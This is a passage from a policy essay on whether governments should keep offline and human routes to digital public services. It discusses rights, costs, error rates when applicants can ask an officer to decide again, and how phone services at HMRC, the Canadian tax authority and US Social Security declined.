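The case law suggests that existing rights protect Ruth but perhaps not Ines. The court rulings on digital services in France, Belgium and the UK all protected people who couldn't use an online procedure. Ines would have to rely on the right to private life, and a judge might well think that having to install one app is too minor an interference. If her bank, her landlord, her doctor and the tax office each required an app, the total effect on her life would be much greater, but courts usually judge one requirement at a time. An explicit right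 would avoid this problem.

The 2026 article also cites the right to good administration in Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes the right to be heard and to be given reasons for decisions. The Estonian scholar Mart Susi argues that this right applies offline as well as online, and he sees the right not to use the internet as a safeguard against moving public administration entirely online. But Article 41 applies to the EU's own institutions, so Ines couldn't rely on it directly against a city housing agency.

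### Who should pay for a preference?

Supporters of digital-only services can accept everything said about Ruth and still object to paying for Ines. She can use the app, and they see no reason for other taxpayers to fund a clerk because she doesn't want to. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin similarly argued in 1981 that if a man deliberately acquires a taste for plovers' eggs and old claret, society doesn't owe him extra money to make him as contented as people who like beer.

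Ines could reply that she hasn't acquired an expensive taste, but kept a habit that was cheap until the agency closed its counter. This helps her a little, but many habits become expensive when the world changes, and nobody compensates people who miss the corner shop. Her better reply is that she can't go elsewhere. Dworkin's man can eat something else, while Ines has only one housing agency and one tax office. States also already bear some of the cost of accommodating people's convictions. Britain, for example, did not require online VAT returns from members of religious societies that forbid computers.

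This reply doesn't give Ines a right to an offline route at any price. Kużelewska and colleagues say the right would have to be limited and proportionate, and would protect individuals rather than companies trying to avoid transparency. They also accept that in an emergency such as the Covid-19 pandemic, digital tools may temporarily be the only way to provide some services. The cost of serving Ines offline depends mainly on whether the agency already has to keep staff and forms for people like Ruth, in which case one more form costs little.

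### Would training and free phones do more good?

Money spent on counters can't also be spent on phones, connections or lessons, which might help offline people more, and with more than housing benefit. This objection is quite strong in Ruth's case, because she has nothing against apps, and a newer phone would let her claim the benefit, compare rents and message her son's school. The difference between Romania and Denmark also suggests that governments can make the cost of going online a minor problem.

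Digital skills training is a more limited solution. By 2030, the EU wants 80% of adults to have basic digital skills and all key public services to be available online. Even if it meets both targets, up to a fifth of adults will lack those skills. Some of them will have dementia, poor eyesight or trouble reading, and having someone fill in the form with them will help more than lessons. Others will learn eventually but need help sooner, for example to get this month's rent paid.

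The studies from Social Security and Indiana also suggest that people drop out for reasons other than lacking a device or skills. Many gave up because nobody answered the phone, or because they made a mistake that the notice didn't explain. A free phone wouldn't have solved these problems, so governments need to offer an offline route as well as training and devices. As the 2026 article points out, offering only more digitalisation can turn the right to use the internet into a duty.

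### Is the internet different from the car?

Dominant technologies make life harder for people who don't have them. Cars drew shops to the edge of town, so people without a car spend time and money on the bus to reach them. Few people think this gives non-drivers a right to a world arranged for pedestrians. Kużelewska and colleagues list a version of this objection in which critics ask whether people could also refuse electricity.

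The comparison with not driving is fair for much of social life. If Ines's friends arrange everything in a group chat and forget to tell her, she has lost something, but nobody has wronged her. The comparison is less fair when a public authority requires people to use the technology to exercise a legal right. People who don't drive put up with distant shops, but they would rightly object if the tax office accepted returns only at a drive-through window.

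Literacy is probably a closer comparison than the car. States have taught nearly every child to read for more than a century, and reading is at least as useful as the internet. Yet German courts still write down spoken applications from people who come in, because some people can't write, or can't write well enough for the purpose. Literacy became nearly universal without becoming an absolute requirement for being heard.

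To install a smartphone app, people usually need an account with Apple or Google and have to accept that company's terms. A housing agency that accepts claims only through an app therefore requires its claimants to become customers of a private company, which a paper form or an ordinary website doesn't do.

### From people who can't to people who won't

If the only reason to keep a paper form is that some people can't use the app, an agency can offer the form to them and refuse it to Ines, who can use the app. Schleswig-Holstein plans something similar, and Denmark's exemptions from digital post worked in much the same way.

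But then somebody has to decide who can't, and claimants have to prove it. Extra steps put people off, and evidence from Social Security suggests that they put off people with little education most. Ruth might manage a short form and get lost in a long one. Proving to an official that she can't cope could be harder for her than the claim itself, and some people would rather lose money than admit it. An agency avoids all this if it gives the form to anybody who asks, though Ines would then get it too.

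People's ability to use digital services also changes. Ines could lose her phone, break her wrist or spend a month in hospital, and in thirty years she may find new devices as baffling as some pensioners find today's. If an offline route were open to everybody, she could use it without having to apply for an exemption when she was least able to.

Laukyte's reading of the Spanish law fits this reasoning. She thinks the law is meant to include people who lack the means or skills to go online, not to let people who have them stay offline. Yet the law generally lets individuals choose freely without giving reasons, so in practice it is enough for Ines, even though legislators wrote it mainly for other people.

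This basis is fragile, however, because the case for not asking questions weakens as the people who need help become fewer or easier to identify. Spain, for example, obliges companies to use the electronic route because it can assume that they are able to. If nearly everybody could one day use digital services easily, the argument would no longer cover Ines, and she could rely only on autonomy and privacy.

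Those arguments are stronger against requiring a smartphone than against requiring the internet. An agency that accepts claims on an ordinary web page, which people can open on a library computer, meets most of Ines's objections and makes no one buy a particular device or open an account with Apple or Google. A web page is also much cheaper to provide than a counter, so the complaint about paying for her preferences is much weaker. It would have let Ruth claim without her nephew's phone too, unless she had also needed somebody to explain the question about household income.

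## What does a second route cost, and how can it work well?

Governments save money when people go online, and they can get most of that saving without closing the other routes. In January 2026 the British government estimated in *Government customer services to be modernised with help of industry experts* that moving phone, post and in-person work online could save £4 billion. It also promised to keep telephone and face-to-face options for people who are less confident with technology, according to Civil Service World's *'Brits deserve better': DSIT launches CustomerFirst unit to transform public services*.

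### What a call or a letter costs

The *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026), British guidance on making the case for digital projects, gives a worked example in which an online transaction costs 25p, a phone call £4 and a letter £8. These figures are illustrative, but the ratios between them are similar to older ones. The government's *Digital Efficiency Report* (2012) found that for some services a phone transaction cost almost 20 times as much as an online one, a postal one about 30 times as much and a face-to-face one about 50 times as much.

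The results depend on which costs an agency counts. The 2026 framework leaves out offices and corporate overheads, while older official guidance, *Measuring success*, includes accommodation and a share of top management's costs. Leaving out the building makes a counter look cheaper than it is. Some departments don't know what the individual stages of their services cost, according to *Government urged to improve cost data to help boost public service productivity*, a 2025 summary by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog.

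Online services aren't always cheaper. In 2019-20, a new digital agency in the Australian state of Victoria handled so few online transactions that each one cost it A$46.54, compared with about A$21 for a face-to-face one, according to iTnews' *Service Victoria a 'missed opportunity', audit finds*.

The British government's framework estimates that digitising every government service would save £1.5 billion a year. This assumes that at most 90% of transactions go online, because some people, like Ines, will always be unable to use online services or choose not to. Raising the limit to 100% would save only another £166 million a year.

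### A million applications

Suppose an agency receives a million applications a year and 3% of applicants ask for a person to decide. If each case takes an officer 40 minutes, the 30,000 cases take 20,000 hours. At £30 an hour, that costs £600,000, or 60p for each of the million applications. If 20% of applicants asked for a person, roughly the share who preferred a human interviewer in the Philippine hiring experiment, the cost would be £4 million, or £4 per application.

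The true extra cost would be somewhat lower, because some of these applicants would otherwise have asked for a review after the software refused them. But the calculation assumes that the agency can hire exactly the hours it needs, which is realistic if the officers work in one building and take cases by post and phone. At 1,600 working hours a year each, 13 officers could handle the 3%.

Counter staff cost the same however few people come. If the agency keeps 40 local offices open with two officers in each, it pays £3.84 million a year for the 80 officers, before rent. With 30,000 visitors, each case costs £128 instead of £20. The same officers could handle about 192,000 cases, so the cost per case would fall to £20 if 19% of applicants used the counters.

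A human decision can be cheap even when few people want one, while a local offline route is expensive until many people use it. An agency can reduce the cost by sharing a counter with the tax office or the library. It should interpret the cost per visitor carefully, because that figure rises every year as people go online, even if spending on counters stays the same.

### Help with the form, and software on the phone

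Assisted digital help, in which a member of staff helps someone use the online service, costs less than a full second route. The average call that an adviser answers at HMRC, the British tax authority, takes just under 14 minutes, according to the National Audit Office's *Customer service* (2024). At £30 an hour, that is about £7 of an adviser's time. A call like this could have answered Ruth's question about household income, but software would still have decided her claim.

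AI-answered phone lines, which also work without the internet, are cheaper still. The British framework reports that Derby City Council's line handles 45% of incoming calls. It also reports that an AI system at the charity Citizens Advice Scotland cut annual costs from £500,000 to under £30,000 and waits from 24 hours to under a minute.

But software can handle a call without solving the caller's problem. According to *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), a report by the agency's inspector general, automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month to the US Social Security helpline in the 2025 financial year, up from about 300,000 the year before. Callers can fill in a satisfaction survey after speaking to an employee, but not if they only dealt with the automated service.

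Reaching a person doesn't guarantee a right answer either. When Canada's auditor general tested the tax authority, its chatbot answered about a third of questions correctly, and its live agents correctly answered fewer than one in five questions about personal income tax, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025). The chatbot followed fixed rules, and current AI models would probably do much better. The voice assistant that read Ruth's refusal back to her would have been more useful if it could also record her new hours and send the file to an officer.

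### What a free retry does to mistakes

A second route also changes how many applicants an agency wrongly approves and how many it wrongly refuses. Suppose the software and an officer each wrongly approve 10% of unqualified applicants and wrongly refuse 10% of qualified ones, and everyone the software refuses asks the officer to decide again.

If the software and the officer make their mistakes independently, the officer refuses only a tenth of the qualified people the software refused, so wrongful refusals fall from 10% to 1%. But unqualified people also get a second chance. The software approves 10% of them and the officer approves a tenth of the remaining 90%, so wrongful approvals rise from 10% to 19%.

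| Arrangement | Unqualified people approved | Qualified people refused |
|---|---|---|
| One route only, whether software or officer | 10% | 10% |
| Free retry, independent mistakes | 19% | 1% |
| Free retry, officer repeats half of the software's mistakes | 15% | 5% |
| Free retry, officer repeats all of the software's mistakes | 10% | 10% |

Whether the retry is worthwhile depends partly on how many applicants qualify. Among 100,000 claimants of whom 80,000 qualify, it would prevent 7,200 wrongful refusals and add 1,800 wrongful approvals. If only 20,000 qualified, it would prevent 1,800 wrongful refusals and add 7,200 wrongful approvals. A wrongful refusal of housing benefit can also do more harm than a wrongful approval, since the agency can recover an overpayment more easily than Ruth can recover a lost flat.

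An agency might respond by making both stages stricter. To keep wrongful approvals at 10% overall, the software and the officer could each wrongly approve only about 5%. If that made each refuse 20% of qualified people, only 4% of those willing to try twice would be refused both times. But qualified people who never asked for a review would face a 20% chance of refusal instead of 10%. A generous right of review could therefore hurt the people who don't know about it.

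An officer tends to repeat the software's mistakes when she relies on the same outdated payroll records or trusts the score in front of her. They also share some mistakes because certain cases are hard for everybody. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), untrained people checked pairs of faces that a recognition system had wrongly matched. They caught about 80% of the false matches at the system's strictest setting, but did better at looser settings. The few mistakes a strict system still makes presumably involve people who look alike. Officers may therefore add less as software improves, except where they have facts it lacks.

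With an advance opt-out, each applicant uses only one route and so gets only one chance. Both error rates stay at 10% unless applicants know which route suits them. Ruth would choose the officer, who might ask for her payslips, but somebody with forged payslips might choose the officer too. The agency would have to make the choice binding for each application, or people the officer refused could then try the software.

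These sums assume that nobody behaves differently because a second decision exists. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption in professional tennis, where players can ask for a camera system to check an umpire's call. On balls within 20 millimetres of the line, umpires became 8.6 percentage points more likely to call an "out" ball in, and 4.1 points less likely to call an "in" ball out. They didn't become less accurate overall on balls within 100 millimetres of the line, but they made more mistakes of one kind and fewer of the other. Officers who know that somebody may review their refusals could shift similarly towards approving doubtful claims.

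### Keeping applicants honest

Keeping some human decisions may make sense even if people are no more accurate than software. Iakovlev's *Adversarial Elicitation* (2026) studies a decision-maker who needs information that only the applicant has.

Suppose Tom's insurer asks applicants whether they drive carefully and can't check the answers. If its software charges less to those who say yes, everybody says yes and the insurer learns nothing. It could make both answers equally attractive, for example by offering a fixed price for "no" and a gamble between a low and a high price for "yes". Applicants would then have no reason to lie, but also no reason to tell the truth, so they might answer at random.

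In Iakovlev's model, the insurer sends most applications to software that follows a fixed rule and a random few to an underwriter, who sets the price she thinks is right given the applicant's answer. The insurer sets the software to slightly penalize the answer that the underwriter rewards. The two answers are then equally attractive only if they are as informative to the underwriter as possible. If applicants answered at random, she would ignore their answers, and the software's penalty would make one answer clearly better.

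Iakovlev judges each arrangement by the worst stable outcome it could produce for the decision-maker. By this standard, full automation is never the best choice, though the share of decisions made by humans can be as small as the decision-maker likes. In a numerical example, an insurer's payoff is 0.21 without any information from applicants and at least 0.23 when humans make a few of the decisions. Full automation could raise the payoff to 0.27, but only if applicants happened to answer truthfully.

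This result depends on the strong assumptions that no answer carries a penalty in itself, that applicants want the same outcome whatever the truth is, and that the underwriter draws the right conclusions from what they say. The model also excludes outcomes in which everybody gives the same answer, although no arrangement in the model can prevent them. Iakovlev cites evidence that people tend to avoid such uniform answers, but they seem quite likely for a question like "Do you drive carefully?" The model fits Ruth's claim poorly, since an officer can check her payslips.

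The model also doesn't support an opt-out, because it assigns applicants to the underwriter at random, and those who could choose would avoid her whenever that benefited them. The guarantee protects the insurer, while the applicants' average payoff in the same example falls from 0.67 to 0.3. An agency persuaded by the model would have officers decide a small random sample of claims.

### How a second route decays

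A second route can exist and still be nearly useless. The National Audit Office describes how HMRC got into "a declining spiral of service pressures and cuts". HMRC expected online services to reduce calls and planned its staffing accordingly. Calls fell, but advisers spent longer on each one, so the workload fell more slowly than the number of calls. Queues grew, and people rang to chase letters that nobody had answered. HMRC estimated that 72% of its calls in 2023-24 were "failure demand", meaning calls that a better service would have avoided. It then closed some phone lines to catch up. In March 2024 it announced further closures, then dropped the plan a day later.

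HMRC had made a similar mistake before. The National Audit Office found that HMRC let too many staff go before it had finished changing its services, and that average waiting times tripled in 2014-15 and the months that followed.

Outsiders find it hard to tell whether an organisation is neglecting a route or trying to drive people away from it. A parliamentary committee was concerned that HMRC had "sought to degrade" its phone service to push taxpayers online, according to Civil Service World. HMRC's chief executive, Jim Harra, called the committee's claims "completely baseless" and said that waits had since fallen by 17 minutes. The BBC's *HMRC denies 'deliberately poor' phone service* reports the committee's finding that in 11 months the system had cut off 43,690 callers who had each waited 70 minutes.

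Canada's tax authority once aimed to answer 80% of calls within two minutes, but since 2019-20 its target has been 65% within 15 minutes. In 2024-25 it answered 18% of calls within 15 minutes, after cutting the number of agents from 7,782 to 4,547 in two years, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres*.

Fees also put people off. Hamburg's planned €40 surcharge is explicit, but an expensive phone number can have the same effect. An older British audit found that about a third of central government helplines charged higher rates and that many people avoided calling them because of the cost, according to the BBC's *Costly government phone lines criticised by watchdog*.

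Staff on this route may have little standing or authority. TIGTA (2025), the inspector general for the US tax authority, reviewed complaints that phone staff had hung up instead of answering questions or refused to let callers speak to a supervisor. In Canada, accuracy made up less than 9% of an agent's performance score. If a fraud team treats a request for a person as a warning sign, the people who most need the route have good reason to avoid it.

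### Rules for a route that works

An organisation should tell people about the second route before they commit to the first. Ruth's form could have stated on its opening page that software would decide, that she could choose an officer, and how long each route would take. The Canadian audit criticised the tax authority for not telling callers their place in the queue, which they needed to judge whether to wait. The National Audit Office wants HMRC to test any reduction in service before making it, and to warn customers in good time.

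Both routes should cost the applicant the same. Equal speed is harder to require, because software takes seconds and an officer takes 40 minutes after a wait. A law could set one deadline for both routes and date every award from the day of the claim, so that choosing an officer delays the money but doesn't reduce it. Even a delay matters for Ruth's rent, so the agency could make a provisional payment while she waits.

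Officers need authority, time, and an employer that judges them on whether their decisions are right. People should also face no penalty for choosing an officer.

Staffing may matter more than any of these rules. The National Audit Office recommends that HMRC plan to cut staff only after a digital service has improved and the department can confidently estimate the benefits. Following this advice would delay some savings, but the spiral at HMRC began when it cut staff in expectation of savings that came late.

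Published statistics let outsiders check how well a second route works, but only if they cover everyone who tried to use it. The US Social Security Administration reported an average phone wait of seven minutes in September 2025. Its inspector general confirmed the figure under the agency's definition, which counts anyone who accepts a callback as having waited zero minutes. Callbacks took about an hour, and callers who stayed on the line waited 19 minutes. About 25 million calls that financial year ended without any service, and the average excludes the time those callers waited.

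Figures for a busy season can mislead too. The US tax authority moves staff to the phones during filing season, and TIGTA found that its main measure of phone service ranged from 92% in January 2024 to 48% that June. Figures for the whole year were not widely reported. The tax authority replaced the measure in January 2026. Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service* recommended one that records whether callers got their problem solved. An agency that offers a human route should publish at least how many people asked for it, how many gave up, how long the rest waited, and how often an officer reached a different result from the software.
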